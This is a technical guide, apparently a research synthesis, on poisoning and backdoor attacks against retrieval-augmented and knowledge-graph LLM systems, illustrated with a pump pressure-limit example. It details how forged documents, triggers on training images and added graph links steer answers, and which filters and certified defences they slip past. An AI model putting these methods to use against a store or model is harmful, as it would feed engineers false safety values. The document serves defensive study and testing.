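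In *Task Matters* (2025), every model tested did worse when a task required knowledge and the prompt contradicted what the model had learned, even when the task called for using only the prompt. The prompt also interfered when the task called for using only the model's own knowledge, though less so when the prompt's claims were implausible. Telling a model to "answer only from the retrieved facts" therefore doesn't guarantee that it will.

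*Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026), a conference keynote, reports that context was least likely to change models' answers about facts that change over time or are in dispute. This is a problem because companies often add a store to keep changing facts current. Both studies deal with context in general rather than with triples, so a team needs to test its own prompt format, using both facts that change, such as who supplies a part, and facts that don't.

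Looking inside the model is not yet a dependable substitute for testing its answers. Researchers have searched for attention heads, small components of a model, that favour either the prompt or memory. But *Memory vs. Context?* cites evidence that a head can switch roles when the degree of conflict between the two changes slightly.

Citations need a separate check because a model can answer from memory and then attach a document that happens to agree. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls a citation correct if the cited document supports the statement, and faithful if the model relied on that document. In the paper's experiment on retrieved documents, up to 57% of citations were unfaithful. An answer of "6 bar" with a link to the right triple might also be unfaithful, and nobody would notice until the triple changed.

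When Zhao and colleagues poisoned the graph, models that were better at graph reasoning lost more points. Testers should therefore report how much a model depends on the store together with how well it resists poisoning.

### Correct outputs from wrongly assigned symbols

*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) describes a reasoning shortcut as a case in which a system predicts accurately and obeys its rules while giving its concepts the wrong meanings. Its example is a car that must stop for a pedestrian or a red light. A network that confuses the two will still stop correctly every time. Even training data with every combination of lights and pedestrians wouldn't expose the error, because the confused network and the correct one produce the same actions. If somebody later added a rule that let ambulances pass red lights, an ambulance using the confused network wouldn't stop for pedestrians.

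*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces shortcuts to symmetries in the rules. Suppose a network must read two digits from 0 to 3, and every training pair adds up to 3. A network that reads each digit d as 3 − d turns 0 + 3 into 3 + 0 and 1 + 2 into 2 + 1, and still gets every sum right. Adding a pair of zeros to the training data would expose this shortcut, because the network would read 0 + 0 as 3 + 3 and answer 6. Extra data doesn't always help, though, as the pedestrian example shows.

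*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (2023) formally defines a reasoning shortcut as a case where the network fits the training answers as well as any network could, but its concepts differ from the true ones. Further training on the same answers therefore provides no signal for correcting them. *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* (2023) shows that final answers alone generally can't identify the correct concepts. Adding a little direct labelling can solve this problem. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) points out that one labelled image of each digit is enough to determine which reading is right.

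The maintenance team could meet the same problem without an attacker. Suppose a network reads the labels on photographed pumps and a rule looks up each pump's pressure limit. The developers trained the network only on photographs and correct limits. Pumps P4 and P7 both have a limit of 6 bar, so the network may have learned to swap their labels without giving a wrong limit. If the manufacturer then lowers P7's limit to 4 bar, the system will give 4 bar for P4 and 6 bar for P7, which could damage P7. A tester can find the fault beforehand by comparing the label the network outputs for each photograph with the real one, as well as checking the final limit.

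### Backdoors in DeepProbLog

An attacker can also create wrong symbols by planting a trigger that changes how the network reads an image. Corallo and colleagues compared DeepProbLog with ordinary neural networks that had the same image encoder, training data and optimisation. The systems differed only after the encoder, where DeepProbLog used a fixed logic program and the ordinary networks used a trained layer.

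The four tasks were addition, multiplication, clothing and driving. In the arithmetic tasks, the network read one handwritten digit and the system received the other as plain data. In the clothing task, the pictured item had to suit the same season as a second, named item and be worn on a different part of the body. In the driving task, the network extracted 21 yes-or-no facts from a street scene, and rules turned them into actions.

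The attacker supplied training data, put a trigger on 10% of the images and changed their answers. The attacker couldn't alter the second digit or item, the rules or the training procedure. The researchers tested each of four triggers twice, once aiming for a single chosen answer and once for any wrong answer, for a total of eight settings. They counted successes only among images that the model classified correctly without the trigger.

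The table gives the targeted results for three triggers: a visible patch, a slight warping of the image and a fake reflection. The fourth trigger, a change to the image's frequencies, failed against both kinds of model in the arithmetic tasks and gave unstable results on clothing.

| Task and target | Ordinary network | DeepProbLog |
|---|---|---|
| Addition: 0, 9 or 13 | 84–100% | 1–10% |
| Multiplication: 0 | 93–100% | 91–100% |
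| Multiplication: 13 | 60–89% | 0% |
| Clothing: bag or trousers | 97–100% | 80–82% |
| Clothing: ankle boot or T-shirt | 98–100% | 55–59% |
| Driving: forward | 51–98% | 59–97% |
| Driving: forward and stop together | 42–100% | 0% |

The rules gave complete protection against impossible answers, such as driving forward while stopping, and very little against a plain instruction to drive forward. The network still learned the trigger. With only 1% of the training images poisoned, DeepProbLog's encoder grouped images with the trigger together. The program provided the protection afterwards, by rejecting symbols that didn't fit.

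Attackers who would accept any wrong answer did much better.

| Task | Ordinary network: patch, warp, reflection | DeepProbLog: patch, warp, reflection |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 98%, 56%, 82% | 93%, 86%, 83% |
| Multiplication | 80%, 83%, 91% | 52%, 1%, 13% |
| Clothing | 100%, 98%, 98% | 78%, 74%, 76% |
| Driving | 95%, 44%, 83% | 96%, 43%, 82% |

The difference between addition and multiplication probably arises because the researchers made each false answer by adding one to the correct answer. For addition, the network can produce these false answers by reading every digit as one higher, and it learned to do so. For multiplication, misreading a digit often can't produce the false answer. If the digits are 3 and 4, the false answer is 13, and no digit times 4 gives 13. An attacker who calculated each false product from a digit one higher would give the network a consistent misreading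 to learn, so the low rates for multiplication may not hold against a more careful attack.

### Counting the answers an attacker can reach

Corallo and colleagues explain the targeted results with a quantity they call reachability:

R(target) = max over z of the share of cases in which the rules turn z and c into the target

Here z is the symbol that the trigger makes the network output, and c is the part of the input that the attacker can't change. If one trigger always produces the same symbol, as the formula assumes, the attacker can reach a sum of 9 in only one case in ten. For example, if the trigger makes every image read as 4, the sum is 9 only when the other digit is 5.

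An attacker who sees the other digit and can choose among several triggers can always reach a sum of 9, because every digit can be paired with another to make 9. A sum of 15 is possible only when the other digit is 6, 7, 8 or 9.

| Target | One trigger, one fixed digit | Attacker picks the digit each time |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of 0 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 |
| Sum of 9 | 1 in 10 | 10 in 10 |
| Sum of 15 | 1 in 10 | 4 in 10 |
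| Product of 0 | 10 in 10 | 10 in 10 |
| Product of 13 | 0 in 10 | 0 in 10 |
| Product of 24 | 1 in 10 | 4 in 10 |

The measured results fit the middle column. When the target was a sum of 0, for example, one attack succeeded in 97% of cases where the other digit was 0 and in no other cases. Reachability limits only attackers whose trigger always forces the same symbol, although the paper presents it as a limit on any attack. The experiments used one trigger at a time, so they don't show how well an attacker with a trigger for each digit would do. A defender should calculate both columns and plan for the right-hand one if attackers can see the rest of the input.

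### When rules protect the answer

Rules are most useful when they compare a doubtful symbol with reliable information from elsewhere. *Does Symbolic Knowledge Prevent Adversarial Fooling?* (Teso, 2020) illustrates both the benefit and the danger. In its example, a network that can read digits from 1 to 4 receives images of a 1 and a 4, and a rule requires the two digits to sum to 5. The network gives the correct first digit a probability of 0.9 but divides its probability almost evenly among the four options for the second. Applying the rule raises the probability of the correct pair from about 0.23 to 0.9.

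An attacker then alters the first image so that the network reads it as a 2 with a probability of 0.9. Without the rule, the system answers (2, 4), with one digit wrong. Adding the rule spreads the error to the second digit, so the system answers (2, 3) and is about 90% confident.

This happens because the second image provides so little information. If the network had given the second digit a probability of 0.97 for 4 and 0.01 for each alternative, the correct pair (1, 4) would have scored 0.1 × 0.97 = 0.097 and (2, 3) would have scored 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009, so the rule would have undone the attack.

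Rules therefore help if the attacker wants a specific answer, the rules exclude that answer in most situations, and they rely on accurate information that the attacker cannot alter. Suppose a trigger makes the network read any pump label as "P9", which has a limit of 16 bar. The team has 20 sites, and a trusted equipment list puts a P9 at only three of them. A rule that accepts only pumps listed for that site limits the attack to those three sites, whereas without the list it would work at all 20.

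At the other 17 sites, the program should refuse to answer. If it instead picks the most likely pump on the site's list, as a system like DeepProbLog would, the engineer may still get the limit for the wrong pump.

### Remove, swap and contradict

The maintenance team can test whether answers depend on its store by making three edits to a copy of it. Unlike in the earlier retrieval tests, the team compares each answer with the one the model gives without a store. The team needs both private facts, such as the limits of Pump P4 (6 bar) and Pump P9 (16 bar), and public facts that the model probably knows, such as standard atmospheric pressure (1.013 bar).

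1. Disconnect the store and ask each question several times. This shows which answers the model can recall or guess.
2. Reconnect the store and ask again. Save the answer, its citation and the retrieved triples.
3. **Remove** the relevant fact and ask again.
4. Restore the fact, then **swap** its value with that of a similar item, so that P4 has 16 bar and P9 has 6. Ask about both pumps.
5. Restore both values, then **contradict** the fact by adding 16 bar for P4 beside the true 6 bar.
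6. As in the retrieval tests, run a control, here by repeating the edits on an unrelated fact and asking about P4.

Before each run, the tester clears saved answers and makes the same edit in every copy of the fact, including text chunks and summaries. Otherwise, the system may find the old value elsewhere in the store and appear to answer from memory.

| Edit | Answer for P4 | Citation | Likely explanation |
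|---|---|---|---|
| Remove | The store has no limit | None | The answer depends on the triple |
| Remove | 6 bar | The deleted triple | A saved answer, or a citation the model made up |
| Remove | 6 bar | A manual page | The tester missed a copy |
| Remove | 6 bar | None | Memory or a guess |
| Swap | 16 bar | The edited triple | The answer follows the store |
| Swap | 6 bar | The edited triple | The citation is unfaithful |
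| Contradict | The two values conflict | Both triples | The model used both |
| Contradict | 6 bar | The true triple only | Unclear; repeat with the triples in the opposite order |

*Compositional Chain-of-Relations for Faithful Knowledge Graph Question Answering with Large Language Models* (2026) suggests a simple way to record whether each answer came entirely from the graph, from a mixture of graph results and the model's own knowledge, or from the model alone. For a pressure limit, the team should accept only answers that come entirely from the graph.

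For public facts, the team has to decide in advance which result counts as a pass. If the store gives standard atmospheric pressure as 1.2 bar and the system answers 1.013 bar, it has ignored its store. *Towards Robust Retrieval-Augmented Generation Based on Knowledge Graph* (2026) lists the ability to disregard incorrect retrieved information as a form of robustness, so a benchmark that measures this would count this answer as a success, though a team that uses the store for corrections would count it as a failure. The safest answer reports the stored value and points out that it looks wrong.

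To test the system that reads pump labels from photographs, the tester changes only P7's limit and submits photographs of both pumps. If the answer for P4 changes and the answer for P7 doesn't, the network has swapped their names. This test won't reveal a backdoor, because the photographs don't contain the trigger. For that, the team has to work out which wrong limits its rules and equipment list would still allow.

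## Choosing and placing defences

A team that finds a false pressure limit in its system's answers can try to stop another before a document enters the store, when the retriever selects facts, or when the model writes the answer. Each defence can inspect only what reaches its stage.

| Stage | Defence | What it inspects | What it can't see | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Construction | Admission control | Who supplied a document and who approved it | A false figure in an approved document | Delay for genuine updates |
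| Construction | Schema validation | The form of a triple | Whether the triple is true | Rules that somebody has to maintain |
| Construction | Conflict rules | Two values for one fact | A false value with no rival | Staff time to settle disputes |
| Retrieval | Provenance filter | The recorded source of each item | Items without a recorded source | Missing facts from unapproved sources |
| Retrieval | Step-by-step checks | Whether the facts along a path fit together | A false path that fits together | More searches per question |
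| Answering | Comparing sources | Whether separate sources agree | A false claim that most of them share | One model call per source |
| Answering | Citation check | Whether the cited text supports the answer | Whether the cited text is true | Correct answers withheld |

*RAGStress* (2026), a benchmark that corrupts what a model retrieves, does not compare filtering, contradiction detection, provenance tracking and refusal under one protocol, but leaves this to future work. For now, teams have to choose a defence mainly by working out what each one could detect in their own store.

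### Admitting documents before indexing

Admission control decides whether a document may enter the store at all. He's thesis on a LightRAG system for UK building regulations recommends a manifest, a list of approved documents with a hash for each. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes if anybody alters the file. The maintenance team's process could run like this:

1. New files arrive in a folder that the extraction program can't read.
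2. Software records each file's hash, the route it came by and the account that sent it.
3. A named person checks the file with the manufacturer, using contact details the team already had, and adds it to the manifest.
4. The extraction program indexes only files on the manifest.

The hash shows that the file is the one the reviewer approved, but not that the reviewer was right. Anyone who can edit the graph directly can bypass the review, so the team still needs database permissions to limit who has that access.

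He's experiments show why the check has to come before indexing. They used a filter that runs later, when the system has already searched the store, and gives each passage a trust score:

trust = w₁ × (on the manifest) + w₂ × (hash matches) − w₃ × (can't be traced to the manifest)

Each bracket is 1 or 0, and the w's are fixed weights. Approved passages scored 2 and the attacker's scored −1, which kept the attacker's passages out of the prompt without anyone judging their content. In one defended run, the search returned about 55 injected passages per poisoned question, but none of the 2,876 passages that reached the model came from the attacker's 360 documents.

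With only this filter switched on, 5 of 216 answers to poisoned questions still gave the attacker's value, and none of the five cited an injected passage. In a repeat of the test, He captured the full prompt three times for each of two such questions. In all six prompts, the false claim appeared in the descriptions of entities or relations but not in any passage. LightRAG had written those descriptions during indexing by merging text from several documents, and it kept no record of which document each part came from.

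This gap also hid how much accuracy the filter could lose by excluding genuine documents. He indexed a genuine 2026 amendment, left it off the manifest, and asked 20 questions that depended on it. The system got 3 right without the amendment, 17 with the amendment indexed but filtered, and 16 with it on the manifest. The filter seemed not to reduce accuracy because the amendment's content got past it. For 16 of the questions, He could trace the amendment by its distinctive wording. That wording reached the prompt through the descriptions in 14 cases and never through a passage.

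The filter also penalised passages that only one search route found. This penalty was harmless with LightRAG's local graph search, but accuracy on clean questions fell by 32 points with the global search. A team should therefore test the provenance score separately from any measure of unusualness bundled with it.

### Recording provenance for every stored item

The store needs a source record for each entity, relation and generated description, as well as for each passage. The program that reads a file should write this record based on the file's upload route. If the model fills it in from the text instead, it can record a false bulletin as approved because the bulletin begins "Issued by the manufacturer".

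Relations are fairly easy to filter by source. If the manual and an email both state that Site A uses Pump P4, the store records both sources for that relation, and the filter drops it only if neither is approved. Merged descriptions are harder to filter because one paragraph can mix approved and unapproved sentences. The store can instead keep a separate description for each source and join only the approved ones when somebody asks a question.

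Community reports draw on many documents, so deleting every report with an unapproved source could remove most of them. Suppose 2% of documents are unapproved and a report draws on 50 documents chosen at random. The chance that at least one is unapproved is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. For reports, building separate graphs from approved and unapproved documents is more practical.

Untrusted content can also affect an answer without appearing in the prompt. He's thesis cites *Selection Integrity for LLM Graph Memory* (2026) for the point that an untrusted change to the graph's structure can alter which trusted records the search selects. Suppose a user asks about Pump P4, and an unapproved email has added ten links to Pump Q7. A search that ranks entities by their links may then rank Q7's approved manual above P4's. Every retrieved record would come from a trusted source, but the model would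 receive information about the wrong pump. The filter therefore has to remove untrusted links before the search ranks anything.

### What schema and ontology validation can establish

A validating schema can reject a pressure limit that has no unit, belongs to a supplier instead of a pump, or lies outside a permitted range. An ontology can add rules that let software detect contradictions. For example, an ontology might state that nothing can be both equipment and a day. If the software then infers from the earlier triple (Site A, uses, Tuesday) that Tuesday is equipment, it can report the contradiction.

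Range rules mainly catch extreme values. A rule that allows 1 to 25 bar blocks a false value of 900 bar but accepts one of 9 bar. The false values it accepts may be more dangerous than those it blocks, since *RAGStress* tested five models and found that moderate contradictions can do more damage than obvious ones.

A schema can also check provenance, for example by requiring every pressure limit to link to a manufacturer's data sheet on the manifest. This is much stronger than a rule about units, because an attacker needs an approved source as well as a plausible number. But the rule checks only that the link exists. A false limit of 9 bar that linked to the real data sheet would pass unless a person or program compared the number with the sheet.

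*Quipu* (2026), a design for a graph store, applies such rules to every write. The store stages the new facts, checks the graph that would result, and then saves or cancels the change. It checks the resulting graph because two limits for Pump P4 can each be valid on their own but conflict with each other. The store records each rejection, so an investigator can see failed attempts. Changing a graph's label also requires authority over labels, so permission to add facts to a graph of unapproved emails isn't enough to relabel it as approved.

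The design's benchmark exposed a mistake that is easy to make with large stores, which often divide their facts among several named graphs. A rule that doesn't specify which graph it covers checks the default graph, which is empty, so bad facts pass. To test for this, the team should try to save an invalid triple in each named graph.

Truta (2026) takes a harder line in *Structure Is Not Security*, a conference talk abstract, arguing that structural validation gives false assurance, that the structure is itself the attack surface, and that the database is the wrong place to look for a defence. The abstract mentions a reproducible proof of concept but reports no results, so it states a position without providing evidence. Her position is consistent with the earlier attacks on extraction, but a database can still enforce useful rules about sources, as long as nobody treats a valid triple as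 a verified one.

### Deciding between two values

When two values conflict, the right response depends on why they conflict. *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes three cases and warns against resolving them all by keeping the newest value.

| Kind of conflict | Pump example | What the store should do |
|---|---|---|
| A newer state replaces an older one | The manufacturer lowers the limit from 6 bar to 4 | Keep 6 bar as history and use 4 |
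| Somebody corrects an error | A clerk typed 9 instead of 6 | Mark 9 bar as wrong for its whole period |
| Both are true in different contexts | 6 bar with a steel housing, 4 bar with a plastic one | Keep both, with their conditions |

The forged histories that Chen and colleagues wrote for KEPo present an error as the first kind. *MemTxn* (2026), a design for updating an agent's memory, shows how such a rule works in software. It compares the words in two facts' subjects and relations, dividing the number of shared words by the number of distinct words across both. If the result is at least 0.60, the software treats the facts as describing the same thing. If matching facts have clearly different values and come from different sources, it treats them as a conflict.

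Assuming the software splits the text into ordinary words, "Pump P4 maximum pressure" and "Pump P4 pressure limit" share three of their five distinct words, which gives a score of 0.60. But "Pump P4 test pressure" also scores 0.60 against the first phrase, so the software would treat a test pressure as a competing value for the limit. If both figures came from the same manual, it wouldn't flag a conflict. In one test setting, the design then picks the newest version. According to the paper, this applies a rule about dates and doesn't establish which value is true.

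*WorldDB* (2026), another memory design, extracts candidate facts, matches their entities to existing ones and reconciles any conflicts before saving the result. The matching step can return "ambiguous" instead of forcing a merge. Each fact has two dates, one for when it became true and one for when the system recorded it. An attacker can invent the first date by writing it in the document, but the store's own clock should set the second. If the team discovers that an attacker used a supplier's mailbox from 3 to 10 May, it can search for everything the store recorded in that period, whatever dates the documents contained.

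For Pump P4, a newer pressure limit should replace the old one automatically only if its source is allowed to change pressure limits. Any other limit should wait for review.

### Checking a question one step at a time

HoG-GRAG, which Alizadeh Noughabi, Zarrinkalam and Dehghantanha presented at the ACL conference in 2026, looks for poisoned facts while the system works through a question. As He summarises it, the method splits a multi-step question into ordered smaller ones, monitors each step for inconsistencies that poisoning would cause, and removes the affected entities and relations. For the limit at Site A, this could work as follows:

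1. The system first asks which pump Site A uses, and then what that pump's limit is.
2. The first search returns both Pump P4 and Pump Q7, although the site file allows only one pump.
3. The system judges the link to Q7 to be the poisoned one and removes it.
4. It looks up the limit for Pump P4 and answers 6 bar.

Unlike a check on the final answer, this defence shows the error where it enters. A false link to Q7 might lead to a true limit for Q7, and that number would not look wrong. The third step is difficult because the system has to remove the right link. GragPoison gives its false relation extra support, so a method that keeps the better-connected pump could remove P4. An attacker who replaces 6 bar with 9 bar in a single triple may also create no inconsistency, because each step still has only one answer.

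He reviewed HoG-GRAG but didn't test it. A team that tries it should test it with both a false link and a replaced value, and count how often it removes true relations as well as false ones. The team should also run it on an unpoisoned graph with genuine conflicts, such as two housings with different limits.

Other retrieval defences examine whole documents. He's review describes RAGuard, a 2026 system by Kumar and colleagues that removes each retrieved document in turn and flags any whose removal changes the answer. It could wrongly flag the only source of a private fact, such as the manual that gives 6 bar, because removing that source also changes the answer. The review also cites *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough* (2026), in which a ranking model trained on clean material suppressed injected text, but attackers recovered most of their success by editing about 1% of the characters. Of the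 defences Liang and colleagues tried against GragPoison, only trust labels, which draw on provenance, made a large difference.

### Training the model to cope with a damaged graph

In *DMI-RAG*, Fei, Fei and colleagues instead retrain the answering model. Their work is a poster for the 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, so it has far less detail than a full paper. They distinguish semantic damage, where a relation has the wrong meaning (for example, "test pressure" becomes "maximum pressure"), from structural damage, where missing or false links break a path or make it lead elsewhere.

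The training has a part for each:

- For meaning, the model sees one answer produced from a clean graph and one from a corrupted graph, and learns to prefer the first.
- For structure, it learns to represent a piece of the graph and a harmless variant of it similarly, and a corrupted version differently.

One helper model produces harmless variants, for example by dropping a link, and another produces plausible-looking corruptions. The main model trains against these corruptions for three or four rounds, and the second helper has to make them harder as the main model improves.

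The researchers corrupted 10%, 20% or 30% of the links in a Wikidata graph by adding links, deleting links and changing relations in equal parts. The table gives Qwen-7B's exact-match scores on HotpotQA, which are the percentages of answers identical to the correct one. ATM is an earlier method that trains a model against adversarial text.

| Method | Clean graph | 30% corrupted | Share of score lost |
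|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 38.2 | 19.5 | 49.0% |
| RobustRAG | 41.7 | 28.9 | 30.7% |
| ATM | 43.1 | 30.2 | 29.9% |
| DMI-RAG | 46.2 | 39.8 | 13.9% |

With 10% of the links corrupted, DMI-RAG's score fell by 4.2%, compared with 12.3% for ATM. DMI-RAG also scored more than eight points higher than the competing methods on two other question sets. But the two training objectives that give the method its name account for only part of the gain. The score fell by 4.0 points without the objective for meaning, 2.2 without the one for structure, and 8.3 without the contest between the models.

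The poster also considers three attackers who have full knowledge of the defence. The first targets the training objective for meaning, the second makes changes of limited size, and the third targets meaning and structure together. The poster explains in a sentence or two why each fails, and mentions a detection rate of 100% for the first. It doesn't define what the system detects or give accuracy under any of the three attacks, so a reader can't judge how well the defence withstands an attacker who adapts to it. Fei and colleagues leave formal guarantees to future work.

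Each training round took about 13 hours on 16 A100 processors, so the whole process took roughly 40 to 50 hours. Answers took 38% longer after training, which the poster calls negligible.

The benefit is uncertain for Pump P4, because changing 6 bar to 9 leaves the relation sensible and the path intact, and the model has no independent knowledge of the right number. The harmless variants with dropped links could also teach the model to treat an incomplete graph like a complete one, which might make it less likely to detect a missing limit. An exact-match score doesn't reward it for reporting that the limit is missing. A team that trains a model this way should repeat the deletion tests afterwards.

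### Comparing independent sources

*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) compares documents by the answers they lead to. A model answers the question from each retrieved document separately. A second model then checks every pair of answers for contradictions, and software finds the largest group of documents whose answers don't contradict each other. If two groups are equally large, the software picks the one with higher-ranked documents. The first model then answers the question from that group alone. For ten documents, this takes 11 answers and 45 comparisons.

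Suppose a system resolves conflicts between documents by majority. If the manual, a data sheet and a work order list a pressure limit of 6 bar and two emails list 9, the system keeps the first three. But if the manufacturer has just lowered the limit to 4 bar, the system discards the one document with the new limit because three older ones list 6. A majority is also poor evidence when its figures were copied from one another. If the figure in the work order came from the manual, the two should count as one source, but the system can detect this only if it records where each figure came from.

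The tie-break uses rank as a sign of reliability. Shen and colleagues designed the method for web search, where it is hard to push a page to the top. In a graph search, extra links can raise a false fact's rank, so a team using the method there should supply a separate measure of trust.

### When a guarantee counts documents but the attack adds triples

Some defences come with a mathematical proof that a limited number of false documents can have only a limited effect. An early one, RobustRAG by Xiang and colleagues (2024), divides the retrieved passages into separate groups, generates an answer from each, and combines the answers so that a corrupted minority can't decide the result.

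Shen and colleagues prove a guarantee for their own method. If the attacker controls at most a fifth of the retrieved documents and the contradiction model rarely errs, the chance of selecting a false document falls rapidly as the number of documents grows. With m honest documents, the permitted error rates are:

- for two honest answers wrongly marked as contradictory: less than μ/m
- for a missed contradiction between an honest answer and a false one: less than ((1 − μ)m − 1) / ((1 + δ)em)

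Here e is about 2.718, and μ and δ are small constants, with μ below one half. With ten documents, two of them false, m is 8. The first error must then stay below about 6%, even with μ close to one half, and that value of μ limits the second error to about 14%. A smaller μ raises the second limit towards 32% but lowers the first towards zero. With 100 documents, 20 of them false, the first limit drops to about 0.6%. The proof needs many documents, but each extra document reduces the error allowed. The contradiction model that Shen and colleagues used scores about 91% on an ordinary test and 70% on a deliberately difficult one. These scores don't measure the same errors, but they suggest that the conditions would be hard to meet.

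Tan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *PRA-RAG*, prove something different. Their method forms every group of n texts from the K retrieved, turns each group into a vector, and finds the smallest region that contains more than half of the vectors. It then averages the texts of the group at the centre. The guarantee needs groups without false texts to be in the majority:

C(K − ε, n) > ½ × C(K, n)

C(K, n) is the number of ways to choose n texts from K, and ε is the number of false texts. With eight texts in groups of three, there are 56 groups. One false text leaves 35 clean groups, which is a majority, but two leave only 20. Groups of two would tolerate two false texts, since 15 of the 28 groups would be clean.

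On one question set with 20% of the retrieved texts poisoned, the attack succeeded 1% of the time and accuracy was 71%. But the theorem limits only how far the combined vector can move. Sentences that give 6 bar and 9 bar can be nearly identical, so their vectors are probably close together, and a small movement could change the answer. The paper also states that the method doesn't need clean and false texts to be separated, yet later assumes they are when arguing that the centre stays with the clean ones.

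Neither guarantee carries over directly to a graph, because both count false items among those retrieved. If the retriever returns eight triples, one false document may have supplied two of them, which is already too many for groups of three. With ten triples, a false document that supplies three exceeds the limit of one fifth in Shen and colleagues' proof. Merging can also combine nine honest documents and one false one into a single description, and the proofs don't cover items that are partly false. A false document can also change the ranking without supplying any of the retrieved triples.

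The software could restore the count by grouping triples by source document and treating each group as one item, so that each document has one vote however many triples it adds. This requires complete provenance, and a relation supported by several documents has to stay divided by source. Grouping also fails on many questions that need a graph. For example, the site file lists the pump Site A uses and the manual lists the pump's limit, so the question can't be answered from either document alone.

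A team could instead group all approved documents by supplier. This also stops an attacker from gaining votes by sending more files. Questions that need facts from two suppliers would still fail. None of the works discussed here proves a guarantee for a text-derived graph, so a vendor who claims one should explain what counts as a single false item and how many triples it can produce.

### Checking citations and refusing to answer

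A citation check compares each sentence of an answer with the text it cites. One implementation used a model to decide whether the text supports the sentence, contradicts it or does neither, and withheld the answer unless the text supported it. LightRAG cites whole files rather than passages, so the checker compared each sentence with many unrelated passages. It rejected almost everything that the source didn't state literally and withheld most answers, including answers to honest questions. The check needs citations to individual passages or triples, and the team should set its strictness on clean questions before using it.

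Even a precise citation check can't detect a false source. If the store contains a false bulletin that gives 9 bar, the answer "9 bar" matches its citation. In He's tests without the provenance filter, the checker tended to assign higher confidence to wrong answers than to right ones, because the injected text supported the wrong ones. A citation check should therefore come after a provenance filter, where it can catch figures the model recalled or made up.

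A reference table avoids that dependence on the store. The graph defence by He used a table of 145 hand-checked values and removed any relation that contradicted one. It had no measurable effect in the tests, partly because the table covered only about half of the questions, and partly because the attack made false claims about when a rule applied instead of changing the rule's number. Such a table is better suited to catching a false pressure limit. The maintenance team could list the limits of all its pumps from their data sheets, then check every relation and every number in the final answer against that list.

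When a check fails, the system can refuse to answer, but an attacker may then try to cause refusals. Tan and colleagues cite a denial-of-service attack by Shafran and colleagues (2024), in which one "blocker" document makes a system refuse a chosen question. If a single unapproved value of 9 bar causes a refusal, anybody who can send an email can stop engineers from getting the limit for Pump P4. When the system refuses, it should therefore give the name and location of the data sheet, and it should alert the team if it repeatedly refuses questions about one pump.

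### A false 9 bar from an unregistered document

Suppose a false service bulletin in the shared folder states that Pump P4's limit is now 9 bar. The bulletin is not in the manifest, but the extraction program reads it anyway. The store then holds the bulletin's text, the triple (Pump P4, maximum pressure, 9 bar), and the merged description "Pump P4 is a feed pump with a limit of 6 bar, later raised to 9 bar."

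Suppose an engineer asks for the limit at Site A. A filter that checks only passages removes the bulletin's text and keeps the manual. The triple and the merged description still go into the prompt, so the model may answer 9 bar. Because the system can cite only files and passages, it may cite the manual, which gives 6 bar. The filter has removed the one citation that could have led the engineer to the suspicious bulletin.

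A filter that also covers graph descriptions drops the 9 bar triple because its only source is unregistered. It replaces the merged description with the part that came from the manual and, when ranking the results, ignores any links the bulletin added. As a result, the model receives only the 6 bar value.

The choice is harder when the unregistered document is genuine, like the earlier notice that lowered the limit to 4 bar because of cracked housings.

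| Set-up | False bulletin: 9 bar | Genuine notice: 4 bar |
|---|---|---|
| Filter on passages only | May answer 9 bar and cite the manual | May answer 4 bar and cite the manual |
| Filter on passages and descriptions | 6 bar | 6 bar, which is now too high |
| Same filter, with a warning about pending documents | 6 bar, with a warning | 6 bar, with a warning |

The passage filter is a poor way to let genuine notices through, because it also lets the false bulletin through. The maintenance team should cover the descriptions too, preferably by keeping unregistered documents out of the graph. A separate program can search the waiting files for pump names and add a warning to the answer: "An unreviewed document mentions Pump P4. Check with the duty engineer before changing the pressure." The warning shouldn't repeat the new figure, or the engineer would still see the false value of 9 bar.

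Somebody then has to review the document quickly. The team might allow an hour to review anything that mentions a pressure limit, and cap how many warnings one sender can trigger. If the reviewer approves the false bulletin by mistake, both filters will accept it. The table of data-sheet limits would still flag 9 bar, as long as the person who updates the table isn't the one who approved the bulletin.

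## Scoring attacks and defences

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attacked questions on which the attack counts as successful. For example, a tester might plant a false limit of 16 bar for Pump P4 and ask 100 questions that depend on it. The same 100 answers can give very different rates, depending on what the scorer counts as a success, how many questions the system got wrong before the attack, and how the scorer treats refusals.

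### What counts as a success

The table applies three common scoring rules to possible answers about Pump P4, whose true limit is 6 bar.

| Answer | Any wrong answer counts | The attacker's value appears | The attacker's value appears, the correct one doesn't, and the system didn't refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| "16 bar" | Success | Success | Success |
| "10 bar" | Success | Failure | Failure |
| "I can't confirm a limit" | Success | Failure | Failure |
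| "6 bar, not the 16 bar in the bulletin" | Failure | Success | Failure |
| "6 bar until May, 16 bar since then" | Success, if the scorer reads the whole answer | Success | Failure |

Liang and colleagues counted any wrong answer as a successful attack in most of their tests. Zou and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the attacker's answer appeared anywhere in the output. The thesis by He on building regulations uses the strict rule in the last column.

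The strict rule avoids counting refusals and ordinary mistakes as successful attacks, but it misses answers such as "6 bar until May, 16 bar since then", which could persuade an engineer to set 16 bar. All 18 answers repeated He's forged amendment notices, but none counted as a success. A typical answer gave the true width of an escape stair, 800 mm, as the 2019 figure and then stated that a 2026 amendment had changed it to 900 mm.

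Scoring an attack also requires a definition of a "wrong" answer. In one test, none of 4,647 answers matched its reference answer word for word, even when the store was unpoisoned. If every mismatch counted as a success, any attack on this system would have had an attack success rate (ASR) of 100%.

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that comparisons of attack success rates (ASRs) often don't support the conclusions drawn from them, because the rates measure different things or measure them badly. Their main example is jailbreaking (getting a model to break its safety rules), but the argument applies equally to poisoned graphs. If one attack causes any wrong answer 60% of the time and another causes a specific wrong answer chosen by the attacker 20% of the time, the two rates don't show which attack is stronger.

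### Errors made before the attack

Suppose a system answers 80 of 100 questions correctly before an attack and 50 afterwards. If any wrong answer counts, the ASR is 50%, although 20 of the answers were wrong already. A tester can correct for this in two ways:

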